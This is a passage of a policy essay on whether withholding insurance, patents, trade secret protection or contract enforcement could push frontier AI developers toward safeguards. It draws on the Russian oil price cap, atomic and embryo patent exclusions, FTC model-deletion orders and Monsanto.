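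The better argument for the cap is that it made selling oil more expensive. Russia had to pay for the fleet, and its tankers now take longer routes, transfer oil at sea and wait for buyers. Russian crude on the water reached 130 million barrels in February 2026, the most in at least a decade. In January exporters had to sell Urals in western India for $8.15 less than the international benchmark, the steepest discount since July 2023. American sanctions and the EU's list of banned ships also contributed, by then probably more than the insurance rule did.

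Coastal countries bear some of the risk. RUSI says that many shadow tankers have reached the age at which mainstream owners scrap them, which makes breakdowns, collisions and spills more likely. Early in 2026 the fleet's operators were looking for tankers 17 to 19 years old. *Mitigating an increased risk of oil spills in the English Channel*, by State Capture: Research and Action and the Kyiv School of Economics Institute, warned the UK inquiry that the price cap had increased the danger there. After a spill, fishers and local authorities may find that no insurer will pay, and sanctions on Russian insurers can make this more likely. The UK ship insurer West warned in 2024 that claims involving ships covered by Ingosstrakh, a sanctioned Russian insurer, would be difficult to settle, according to XM's *UK ship insurer West sees problems paying claims with sanctions-hit Russian provider*.

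### Plans for a full ban

In February 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the price cap with a ban on shipping, insuring or otherwise servicing Russian crude at any price. Sweden and Finland had pressed for this, partly because a complete ban would require no proof of price and leave less room for forged documents. Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, resisted. *EU sanctions plan will complete Russia's shift into the shadow fleet*, in Lloyd's List, predicted that the ban would push the fifth of the trade still carried on EU-owned or EU-insured tankers to the shadow fleet.

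On 23 April, the EU adopted a compromise that created the legal power to impose a full ban and extended the plan to refined products, but set no starting date. The member states will decide on one after coordinating with the G7 and the rest of the coalition (Paulson, *EU Sanctions*, 2026). RUSI considers full coordination unrealistic under the current US administration, and Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026) described the plan as stalled in August.

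The cap therefore remains in force. The EU's rules adjust it to follow the market, which would have raised it after the Gulf crisis. In July the member states suspended the adjustment until July 2027 and kept the limit at about $44, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*. This denies Russia the benefit of a higher cap, but whenever oil is expensive, the wide gap between the cap and the market price creates a strong reason to avoid Western ships.

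In November 2026 the European Commission proposed to restrict the use of substitute insurance by banning tankers insured in Russia. It has not defined "insured in Russia", and all 27 member states must agree to the ban. FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) reports that the KSE Institute found Russian insurance on 52 of the 166 shadow tankers it tracked in August. S&P Global found no Russian-insured tankers among those unloading in the Netherlands in November, and one of its analysts expected the ban to have little immediate effect. On 4 December ministers and officials from some 40 countries met in Paris to discuss a "reverse" ban on ships bringing fuel into Russia, where Ukrainian attacks on refineries have caused shortages. MarineLink's *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia* (2026) reports that some EU members oppose the reverse ban.

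### What the tankers suggest about frontier AI

A government that controls nearly all of a valuable protection may lose that control by threatening to withhold it. The Western clubs' 87 percent share looked close to a monopoly, but the threat to withhold their cover gave Russia a reason to build an alternative that other countries could then use. Between the end of 2024 and August 2025, the number of tankers carrying oil for more than one of Russia, Iran and Venezuela rose from 35 to 193, according to S&P Global. The decision rule treats the cost of a substitute as fixed, but the first user pays to create it and later users get it more cheaply. If an AI developer that had been refused insurance at home found a foreign insurer, the next developer could find one more easily.

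Russia could also use state insurers, register tankers under its own flag and even send naval escorts, because its government needed the oil money for a war. A private AI company has less support of this kind unless a government decides that it cannot do without the company's models.

Withholding insurance, unlike refusing a patent, would also leave people harmed by developers that failed the condition, presumably the least careful ones, with the least chance of compensation. Insurers would lose the chance to inspect those developers too. The policy that reduced Russia's choice of insurers similarly left old tankers full of oil passing European beaches with doubtful cover.

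An insurer that accepts a developer's signed statement that it tested a model for dangerous abilities is in much the same position as a P&I club relying on a trader's attestation that oil was sold within the price cap. The developer's statement is harder to check, because the price of oil is a single number on an invoice. A government would do better to ask for evidence from someone who can examine the model, and to penalise the developer for false statements before it penalises the insurer.

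AI proposals may have an advantage in the cost of compliance. Complying with the cap would have cost Russia more than a third of the March price on every barrel, so a fleet of old tankers was cheap by comparison. Testing and securing a model may cost a developer a much smaller share of what the model earns, which would give the developer less reason to build or buy a substitute for the withheld protections.

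## Patents refused for atomic weapons and human embryos

Russian exporters who lost Western insurance had to arrange other cover, but an inventor who fails to get a patent can carry on without one, and everyone else may then use the invention too. A patent does not give permission to use an invention. For that reason, according to the preamble of the European Union's 1998 directive on biotechnology patents, which the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on in *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), patent law cannot replace laws on safety, health or ethics.

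The United States has refused patents on atomic weapons since 1946, and the European directive excludes commercial uses of human embryos from patenting. Neither rule lets anyone qualify for the withheld benefit by taking more care, and the same is true of the American coastal law. The embryo exclusion is the better test of whether refusing patents influences research, because much embryo research remained lawful and privately run.

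### Why Congress refused patents on the bomb

The US government first tried to control atomic weapons by owning the patents on them. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, officials filed patent applications under an obscure law that kept the applications secret. They worried that scientists who held patents might try to control how the government used their inventions, and that an outsider might patent an invention first. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in an NPR report carried by WVIA (2008) that by the end of the war the government "owned patents on practically everything related to atomic energy research".

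The applications even covered the bomb itself. Captain Robert Lavender, a government patent adviser, told a puzzled Senate committee that many people would try to patent bombs once the first had gone off, and that whoever filed first would have a great advantage. James Newman, the committee's former counsel, and Byron Miller were unimpressed, observing in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that any private person who built an atomic bomb would now be infringing government property and could face a civil suit. Wellerstein, in *Patenting the bomb* (2008), also considers patents an inadequate way to control such a weapon, but explains that they mattered to officials when hardly any other law governed it.

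In 1946 Congress barred patents on atomic weapons altogether to keep the inventions secret, since a published patent must describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Some opponents of the bar suggested permanently secret patents instead, but Congress never seriously considered this. Newman and Miller thought the idea absurd because of the confusion whenever someone took a secret patent to court.

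Current law, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bars patents on inventions "useful solely" in atomic weapons. If an invention has other uses, its owner can get a patent but has no rights over its use in weapons. Newman and Miller illustrated such a split with a high-vacuum pump under the 1946 Act, which also covered the production of nuclear material. The patent owner could sue a factory that copied the pump for ordinary industry, but could not stop the Atomic Energy Commission from buying copies to separate uranium. Newman and Miller expected disputes over which uses the Act covered, since its wording could include a stepladder in a uranium plant.

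The government can still learn about inventions it refuses to patent. Anyone who invents something useful in producing or using nuclear material must report it within 180 days, unless they have already described it in a patent application. The patent office must tell the responsible agency about relevant applications and give it access to them. The agency keeps the reports and applications confidential.

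The bar on patents was a minor part of the controls on atomic weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Private production without the Commission's authorisation was a crime. Someone who invented a weapon part needed the Commission's permission to make it and had only one possible customer. Newman and Miller concluded that refusing this inventor a patent took away "nothing of practical value". V in the decision rule was therefore close to zero, so the absence of private atomic bombs in America is not evidence that refusing patents works.

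In 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, it narrowed the patent bar to cover only weapons. By then its fear that private parties would develop atomic weapons had faded, according to *Incentives & Awards*, a government review from about 1976. Companies could now hold full patents on methods of making nuclear fuel, although the government could force them to license the most important patents. Congress evidently thought that patents mattered for attracting private investment.

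### Paying inventors for lost patents

Owners of the patents Congress revoked could claim "just compensation" from the Commission, which appointed a Patent Compensation Board to consider their applications. Someone who invented a weapon part after 1946 had no patent to lose and could only request an award, which the Commission could refuse, as the court explained in *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The U.S. Code requires the agency to consider the invention's usefulness, novelty and importance, the extent of federal funding, and how much the invention has been used.

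The scheme cost little. *Incentives & Awards* reports that the Board received 38 cases in about 30 years and decided 29. The median case took three years and four months, and one took 18 years. Four claims involving billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium settled for less than $1 million in total. One of the four was over basic patents on a method of enriching uranium.

A similar scheme for AI could defeat its own purpose. If a developer that loses a $1 billion patent portfolio for lack of safeguards receives $1 billion in compensation, it has no reason to adopt the safeguards. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by refusing new patents and leaving existing ones alone, but the effect would be slow because a developer could keep enforcing its old patents for up to twenty years.

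### The European exclusion of embryo inventions

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them promising for treating diseases such as Parkinson's. Extracting them traditionally destroyed the embryo. In 1997 Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, applied for a patent on immature nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells. Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent, which led them to refer the case to the Court of Justice.

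The court interpreted the exclusion broadly. It held that an embryo includes any fertilised human egg and some unfertilised eggs that scientists have induced to divide. It also held that an invention is unpatentable if using it depends on the destruction of an embryo, however long ago, even if the application never mentions embryos. Otherwise, the court said, an applicant could escape the exclusion "by skilful drafting of the claim", the part of a patent that defines what others may not copy.

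The judgment did not ban the research. The court noted that the directive concerns only patents. Germany separately restricted imports of embryonic stem cells, which researchers could bring in only with official approval and only if the cells dated from before May 2007. Other European countries were more permissive, and the EU funded some of the work.

Three years later the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed its definition. International Stem Cell Corporation had applied for British patents on processes that used chemically or electrically activated human eggs. The 2011 judgment had treated these eggs as embryos because they begin to develop as an embryo does. The British court pointed out that, according to current science, they cannot become a human being. The Court of Justice accepted that an egg that cannot become a human being is not an embryo, and left the national court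 to decide whether this was true of the company's eggs. Definitions of dangerous AI would probably need similar correction, and a developer might wait years to learn whether its invention qualified.

American law is much narrower. Since 2011 it has barred patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". A stem cell is not an organism, and the rule covers only what the inventor claims, even if making it required destroying an embryo. The United States therefore kept granting patents on embryonic stem cells that Europe refused.

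### What happened to stem cell research

Scientists predicted serious harm from the 2011 ruling. Callaway's *European Court Bans Patents Based on Embryonic Stem Cells* quoted Brüstle calling it "a disaster for Europe". EuroStemCell's *European Court bans stem cell patents* reported that Brüstle's lawyers said more than 100 British and Swedish patents were now open to legal challenge. Austin Smith, a stem cell researcher at Cambridge, told BioWorld that companies in the United States or Asia would commercialise Europe's discoveries.

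The few studies of the exclusion give a less dramatic picture. The largest, *The Ripple Effect of Intellectual Property Policy* (Bregman-Eschet, Bar-Ziv and colleagues, 2014), examines the European Patent Office's earlier refusal, in 2004, of a patent on human embryonic stem cells. It covers 1,047 stem cell inventions for which Israeli companies, universities and hospitals sought patents. The study focuses on Israel because the country's own rules were liberal and its biotechnology companies mostly sold abroad. Applications peaked in 2001, dipped, recovered in 2004 and 2005, and then fell every year except 2007. International applications in all fields of technology rose over the same period, so inventors had not lost interest in patents generally.

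The decline went far beyond the inventions that Europe had excluded. Fewer than 5 percent of the inventions mentioned human embryonic stem cells, but applications fell for stem cells of all kinds, at both the American and European patent offices. Bregman-Eschet and colleagues suggest that an invention anyone can copy in Europe is worth less to investors everywhere, and that frequent changes in the law made the whole field look risky. If they are right, a government might be able to influence developers abroad with a national patent rule. However, something else that made stem cells less attractive to investors could have produced the same pattern, and the researchers concede that they cannot separate the effect of the 2004 decision from that of other policy changes around the same time.

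Israeli scientists did not publish fewer papers on stem cells over these years. The paper infers that commercial research shrank and publicly funded research continued. But a fall in patent applications is an imperfect measure of how refusing patents affects research, because some inventors may have done the same work and kept it secret.

*Patenting embryonic stem cells*, by Debaere, Iserentant and colleagues, found that secrecy was one response to the 2011 ruling. The study was small and based on a student thesis at Ghent University, with interviews at universities, companies and funding bodies in Britain and the Benelux countries. Scientists had not left Europe, but commercial projects had difficulty getting money. A researcher in Brussels said that a funder had put off an application because no industrial partner would join without the prospect of a patent. The remaining option was to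 propose a similar project with no economic purpose, such as treating a rare disease.

Debaere and colleagues also noticed a rapid rise in European patent applications for induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells, without using an embryo. They thought the dispute over patents contributed to this rise, although the 2011 ruling was not a direct cause. If they are right, the exclusion moved inventors towards a legally acceptable alternative, as a safety condition is supposed to do. But these cells were also attractive for scientific reasons and spared researchers the restrictions on using embryos, so they might have spread just as quickly without the exclusion.

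Chinese inventors kept applying for patents even when their chances were poor. China's 2006 patent guidelines excluded both commercial uses of human embryos and embryonic stem cells themselves. By June 2019, applicants had filed 9,292 applications there concerning human embryonic stem cells, the most in any country, according to *From strict moral standards to ethical neutrality*. Only 246 of them, fewer than 3 percent, had succeeded. China has since relaxed its rules.

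### When software companies lost their patents

The American software industry provides better evidence of what companies do without patents. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable merely because someone carries it out on a computer. The decision weakened many existing patents at once and made new ones harder to get. It is useful here because it had nothing to do with safety, so companies did not face new safety rules or moral disapproval at the same time.

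*Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to estimate how much patent protection each company had lost. The model compared the wording of existing patents with that of applications the patent office had rejected because of *Alice*. It classed 111,420 of 642,678 patents, about 17 percent, as likely to fail if challenged in court. The paper then compared companies with more and less exposed portfolios, before and after the decision.

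Exposed companies applied for fewer patents, and the researchers estimate that the patent office granted at least 3,237 fewer a year. Large companies spent about as much on research as before, while small ones spent more, perhaps because they needed new products to stay ahead of imitators. Small companies also lost profits and market value. In an earlier draft, Acikalin and colleagues (2022) reported that small companies also had employees sign more nondisclosure agreements. Large companies increased their sales and faced fewer patent lawsuits. They also bought fewer small companies, probably because they could now use their technology without buying them.

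Investors did not expect severe losses either. In the three days around the decision, shares of a company with average exposure underperformed the market by about 0.1 percent, and shares of one at the 95th percentile of exposure by about 0.8 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.8 percent is $8 billion, which would pay for many safeguards. But that reaction measures the cost to companies that depended heavily on the affected patents, and most frontier developers don't depend heavily on patents like these. Google, Microsoft and Amazon even filed briefs supporting CLS Bank, which wanted the patents struck down, while IBM supported the patents' owner.

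*Alice* affected everyone in the field, whereas a safety condition would take patents only from developers without the safeguards. Rivals that kept their patents could then sue these developers for infringement, and the developers would have no patents with which to countersue. This could hurt even a large developer that would have welcomed weaker patents for all. The study of *Alice* therefore probably understates how much a conditional refusal would harm a developer with many patents and aggressive competitors.

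### Refusing patents to frontier AI developers

Google would have more to lose from patent refusals than OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which file few patents or none. A developer that keeps its training methods secret already has a substitute for patents, so S is close to zero and refusing it a patent would give it almost no reason to adopt safeguards.

*Alice* weakens the threat further, because an applicant with excellent safeguards may still fail to get the patent. Examiners cited *Alice* in rejecting 36.2 percent of the applications filed in 2013 for methods of data processing for commerce. If AI developers faced the same rate and every rejection were final, a developer with excellent safeguards would have at most a 64 percent chance of a patent. A patent worth $100 million would then be worth at most $64 million as an incentive.

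Refusing patents could also leave the public knowing less about frontier AI. American patent applications generally become public after 18 months. If a developer kept a new training method secret instead, outside researchers would be less likely to discover its weaknesses, and governments might not learn what the method made possible. Secrecy is preferable when a method is mainly useful for something dangerous, as Congress believed about the bomb. A legislature could keep the government informed in either case by copying the atomic law's duty to report inventions in confidence.

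If rivals already know the method, refusing the patent speeds up copying. Suppose a developer invents a cheap way to train models that can break into computer systems, and would have licensed it to two companies on condition that they secured their models. If there is no patent, any company that learns the method can use it without conditions. An earlier study by Galasso and Schankerman, which Acikalin and colleagues cite, indicates that when courts invalidated patents held by large companies, smaller companies built more on the inventions. That is a benefit in most industries, but in frontier AI the smaller companies might have weaker safeguards than the inventor.

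An applicant could also avoid the condition by leaving the unsafe system out of the patent. Developers seek patents on techniques, such as a way to divide calculations among thousands of chips, and the application need not name any model trained with them. The European courts dealt with this kind of drafting by asking what the invention requires. *Interfacing of Science, Medicine and Law* explains that, before the Brüstle ruling, the European Patent Office refused claims to a product that could be made, at the time of filing, only by destroying embryos, even when the claims did not mention that method.

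The same test would exclude very few AI inventions. Making Brüstle's cells required destroying an embryo, but a company can divide calculations among chips whether or not it skips safety tests. In this respect, most AI techniques are like the vacuum pump, which was as useful in an ordinary factory as in a uranium plant.

A condition on enforcement would suit such techniques better. The patent office would grant the patent as usual, but a court would refuse to enforce it for a developer that had trained or released a model without the safeguards. This also fits the timing, because an application may precede the model by years and the patent's owner may use the technique in many later models. The atomic law has a milder rule. When the government licenses certain patents to other companies, the owner can collect a reasonable royalty but cannot get a court order to stop the use. An AI developer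 without safeguards could similarly keep the income from its patents but lose the power to stop rivals from using them.

### What the TRIPS agreement permits

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, limits all of these designs. It requires members to offer patents in every field of technology for inventions that are new, inventive and useful in industry. Members may not discriminate between fields, either in granting patents or in the rights that patents give. A rule that denied patents only to AI developers, or granted the patents but refused to enforce them, would need to fit an exception.

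The exception that comes closest allows a country to exclude an invention if preventing its commercial use there is necessary to protect public order or morality, which includes protecting human life and health. This is hard to argue when a government withholds a legal protection, because the activity stays lawful. If it allows a company to sell an unaudited model to millions of people, it can hardly claim that preventing the sale is necessary to protect them. Under a looser reading, a country would only have to show that a ban would be justified, not that it has one. Europe's embryo exclusion seems to need something like this reading, since some member states permitted work that the EU would not patent.

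The public-order exception applies to inventions, whereas a safety condition concerns a company's conduct. If a user of a method for dividing calculations among chips skipped an audit, that would not make selling the method a danger to public order. The American bar on atomic weapons patents has a separate justification, because TRIPS lets members protect their essential security interests relating to fissionable material. TRIPS has no equivalent clause for AI, although a government might invoke its broader clause on emergencies in international relations.

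A government that banned the sale of models without safeguards would have a stronger case for refusing patents on inventions useful only in such models. It would still have to show that the ban was necessary, because TRIPS does not allow a country to refuse a patent merely because its own law prohibits using the invention. The developer would also lose far more from the ban than from the refusal of a patent.

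## Ownership of AI models and the contracts they make

Ownership of their models matters far more to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic than patents do, so threatening to withhold ownership puts more pressure on them than threatening to withhold patents. Carrying out the threat is also more dangerous, because ownership helps prevent other people from obtaining a model's weights.

### What a developer owns

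Most frontier developers protect a model's weights by keeping them on guarded servers. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers without obtaining the weights. This physical control doesn't depend on a legal right in the model, so a legislature cannot remove it by withholding legal protection. To end that control, the government would have to seize the weights or order their destruction.

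Trade secret law matters when a developer loses physical control of its model. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 applies only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The owner can sue anyone who obtains it through theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, and any company that knowingly acquires it from them. A rival that independently trains a similar model is not liable. State laws give much the same protection, but if a state withdrew its own, the owner could still sue under the federal act. To remove the protection completely, Congress would have to repeal the federal act and override state laws.

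A developer's contracts bind only those who agree to them, such as employees, cloud companies and customers. Developers commonly forbid customers to train a competing model on the answers they receive, because this can let a rival reproduce some of the model's abilities without access to its weights.

It is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, because American copyright law requires a human author. Engineers write the training software, which copyright covers, but an automatic process sets the weights, which are billions of numbers. A developer could argue that it shaped the weights by choosing the data and the design, but someone who copied them could reply that no human chose any of the numbers. Withholding copyright would therefore take away a right that the developer may not have.

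A legislature could refuse to enforce all three of these legal rights. Refusing to enforce customer contracts would reduce a developer's income without making its model weights public. This threat would be weak against a company that collects payment in advance and stronger against one that relies on long-term contracts with large customers.

### Orders to delete a model

The nearest American precedent for taking a model from its owner is the deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to destroy a model. A deletion order is a remedy for breaking the law, whereas withholding a protection leaves the activity lawful. Its history is still relevant because it shows how much regulators have been willing to take from AI developers and how quickly that willingness can fade.

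The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) created the remedy in 2019 in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had deceptively collected data from Facebook users. The agency gave the firm ten days to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from it. If the firm had deleted only the data, it could have kept using what it had learned from the data. The order probably had little practical effect, because Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 (Research Live, 2019).

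In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had turned on facial recognition for most users without asking them. The company had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the models it had built from users' photos. It had already shut the app in August 2020, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). But it still sold facial recognition software to businesses under the name Paravision, so the order could still hurt its business.

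Similar orders followed against Weight Watchers, the doorbell-camera company Ring, the education platform Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast. None of them was a frontier developer, so the cases are weak evidence of what a deletion order would do to one. Anthropic kept its models in the main American case about a frontier developer's training data. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that the company had infringed copyright by downloading and keeping more than seven million pirated books, and it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. NALSAR Tech Law Forum points out that the remedy applied to the stored books and not to the models' weights.

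### Unlawful data and harmful use

The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that regulators have used one name for two different remedies, as Margot Kaminski explains in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. One is an order based on unlawful data, which stops a company from profiting from information it should not have had. The other is an order based on harmful use. It is closer to a product recall, since it removes a model that is hurting people even if the developer obtained all its data lawfully. Lee traces the shift toward the second remedy to the Rite Aid case, where the FTC objected to how the company used facial recognition in its stores as well as to how it gathered data.

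Suppose one developer trains a harmless translation model partly on stolen emails, and another uses only licensed textbooks to train a model that can design pathogens. An order based on unlawful data would require the destruction of the translation model but not the dangerous one. A safety condition therefore has to depend on what a model can do or how its developer has tested it.

The European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system. Lee observes that recalls of other products usually start with milder measures, such as a warning label or a repair, before a regulator stops sales or requires refunds. A developer could similarly have to restrict a dangerous feature before losing the whole model.

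She also warns that deletion can hurt bystanders and leave the wrongdoer unpunished. If a data supplier broke the law, destroying the frontier model would punish the developer and the thousands of businesses that may build products on it, while the supplier kept its fee. Lee accepts that deletion may still be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, which is the situation that most concerns advocates of AI safety.

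### Whether deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts that deletion can deter companies that would treat a fine as a business expense. He objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful data in the training set is enough to require deleting the whole model. The FTC's wording does not require considering how much the data contributed to the model's value, whether the company knew of the problem, or what the public would lose.

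Deleting a frontier model can be enormously disproportionate. Suppose a developer trains a $10 billion model on ten trillion words, of which 100 million, or 0.001 percent, are unlawful. If every word contributed equally, the unlawful ones would account for $100,000 of the model's value, and deletion would cost 100,000 times as much. Equal contribution is a rough assumption, since a small set of expert medical records could be worth more than a far larger number of ordinary web pages. Even so, Wilf-Townsend is right that traditional disgorgement, which takes only the gains that a wrong produced, would not support destroying such a model. His *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) had already named the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would be disproportionate.

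He proposes that courts first consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If the share is small, courts might still order deletion after weighing the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and to the public, and alternatives such as filtering the model's answers. Kaminski objects that measuring the data's contribution would bring back the difficulty of putting a dollar value on privacy harms. Deletion appeals to regulators partly because it avoids that difficulty.

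The calculation also assumes that the model is irreplaceable. If the developer could train a replacement without the unlawful data for $1 billion and would lose $500 million in sales meanwhile, deletion would cost it $1.5 billion rather than $10 billion. The same decision rule applies, with retraining as the substitute. That cost would still justify many safeguards if the developer expected a deletion order.

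### The FTC's retreat in 2025 and 2026

That expectation has weakened. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the agency cancelled a 2024 order that had stopped Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. The order had not required Rytr to delete a model. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the agency's first action under the plan. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the original complaint had not shown any violation of the law, and that an AI tool is not illegal merely because someone might misuse it.

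The OkCupid case of March 2026 is more relevant to deletion. The FTC alleged that in 2014 the dating site violated its privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition developer in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Under the earlier approach, models trained on the photos would have been an obvious target for deletion. But the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) does not require anyone to delete data or models. It forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. Both FTC commissioners approved the order, according to the agency's announcement.

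Clarifai deleted the photos and the models anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC a week after the settlement. The publicity may have been enough to prompt this, although models trained on photos from 2014 were probably not worth much by then.

On the day the agency announced the settlement, one of the two commissioners, Mark Meador, told a conference that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, interpreted this as a sign that the agency might abandon these remedies. The agency was still ordering companies to delete data in June 2026, when it told an education company to delete unnecessary records after a breach that exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students,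 according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

The FTC still pursues companies that lie about their AI products (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). A developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model could therefore still face a case, but a developer that made no promises would be at less risk of one.

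Congress never passed a law specifically about deletion orders, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on them. The agency could therefore stop using them without anyone's approval. If developers' estimate of the chance of a $1.5 billion deletion fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, their expected loss would fall from $150 million to $15 million. A statute requiring courts to refuse a protection would be harder for a new administration to reverse.

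### If an unsafe model lost trade secret protection

Congress could amend trade secret law to exclude models that lack the required safeguards. The developer could still keep the weights private on its own servers. Breaking into those servers would still be a crime, and an employee who copied the weights would still be breaking a contract. But a rival that bought the stolen weights could use them without facing a trade secret claim.

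Suppose a stolen copy of a model would cost its developer $5 billion in lost business, and trade secret law lowers the yearly chance of theft from 6 percent to 4 percent by deterring employees and rivals. Removing that protection raises the chance by 2 percentage points, which costs the developer an expected $100 million a year. If a stolen copy that is handled carelessly would cause the public $50 billion of harm on average, the same increase adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, ten times the developer's loss.

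The harm from stolen model weights would be hard to reverse. A court can order a company to return stolen files only if it knows who has them and the law still treats taking them as wrong. Someone who obtains the weights can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer that failed the condition for legal protection might have been careless about testing but still refused to serve known criminals, whereas a buyer of the stolen weights might serve anyone.

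A developer might respond by improving its security. If spending $60 million a year on stronger locks and closer monitoring of staff would bring the chance of theft back down to 4 percent, the developer would do it, since that is cheaper than losing $100 million. Unlike most substitutes for a withheld protection, better security is itself a safeguard. But it does not make the model safer for the developer's own customers, and a developer confident in its security could skip the tests.

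Trade secret law already contains a mild version of this condition, because it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A legislature could specify what counts as reasonable for frontier models, such as encrypting the weights and limiting how many employees can access them. The threat of losing protection would then encourage developers to guard against theft. But if a developer failed to comply, its weights would be both easier to steal and less legally risky for a rival to use.

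Under a safer design, a developer without safeguards could still ask a court to make a thief stop using the weights and destroy every copy, but any damages would go to the state. This reverses the royalty-only rule suggested for patents, which makes sense for harmless techniques because the public benefits from their wide use, but not for unsafe models. The threat of losing damages would be weak, though, since developers would much rather stop a thief than collect money.

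### Compensation under Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so a developer whose model lost protection might demand payment.

Monsanto could sell its pesticides only after giving the Environmental Protection Agency data on their safety, which it had spent more than $23.6 million producing. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of this data to the public and to use it when considering rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that whether this was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential. Monsanto could reasonably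 rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. The company had no claim for data it submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticides. The Court did not block the law, but left Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards.

By this reasoning, a legislature would take the greatest risk by withdrawing protection from existing weights, because developers spent billions of dollars on them while the law protected them. A law limited to models trained after it passed would be much safer. It would also take effect faster than a similar limit on patents, because frontier developers usually replace their best models within a year or so.

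Even a law for future models could face a challenge. Monsanto received government permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, whereas a developer may train and sell a model without permission. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that the government could not treat selling raisins as a special benefit and demand part of the crop in return. It distinguished raisins from pesticides, which are dangerous. A developer would compare its model to raisins, and the government would compare it to pesticides. The government would have the better argument if the model could help someone build a weapon. The government could strengthen its position by offering a real benefit, such as a liability shield, in return for accepting the condition.

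The government could also argue that it had not taken anything. In Monsanto's case the agency itself would disclose and use the data, whereas here the government would only stop helping the owner sue others. The developer could reply that a trade secret is property mostly because its owner can exclude others from it. If a court agreed and compensated the developer in full, the payment would cancel the incentive, as it would for patents.

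Another obstacle is TRIPS, the international trade agreement that limits patent refusals. It also requires countries to protect trade secrets, and its exception for public order applies only to patents.

### Contracts that the human party could cancel

A government could instead target what a model does after release. Companies increasingly use AI agents, which can negotiate purchases and do other tasks with little supervision. Contracts made this way are generally binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises agreements made by automated systems even when no person reviews them.

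*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents to be designed to obey it, at least where the stakes are high. Such an agent would refuse to commit fraud even if its user ordered it to. The paper calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". One way to discourage their use would be to make certain contracts voidable. A person induced by such an agent to accept a disadvantageous contract could cancel it or keep it, but the company using the agent could not cancel.

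A person can already cancel a contract if the other side obtained it through a serious misrepresentation on which the person reasonably relied, so a customer deceived by an AI agent may have a remedy today. The proposal would extend this rule so that a customer might be able to cancel a bad contract without proving that the agent lied, if the company had used an agent designed without a commitment to obeying the law.

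The company using the agent would bear the loss, but the developer would risk losing sales. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 contracts a year, each worth $200 in profit, and customers could cancel 5 percent of them because the agent does not qualify. The company would lose $1 million a year, so it would pay up to that much more for an agent that qualified, which would give developers a reason to build one. Lenders put similar pressure on coastal builders when they began requiring flood insurance.

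People who deal with AI agents could also abuse the rule. If a supplier agreed to sell copper to an AI agent for $1 million and the market price then rose to $1.3 million, the supplier could gain $300,000 by claiming that the agent was badly designed and cancelling the contract. To prevent this, a court should judge the terms by the conditions when the parties agreed, and require anyone who wants to cancel to do so promptly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already has a similar but narrow rule. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system can cancel if the system gave no chance to correct it, but must notify the other side promptly and must not have benefited from the deal. This gives online shops a reason to ask buyers to confirm their orders.

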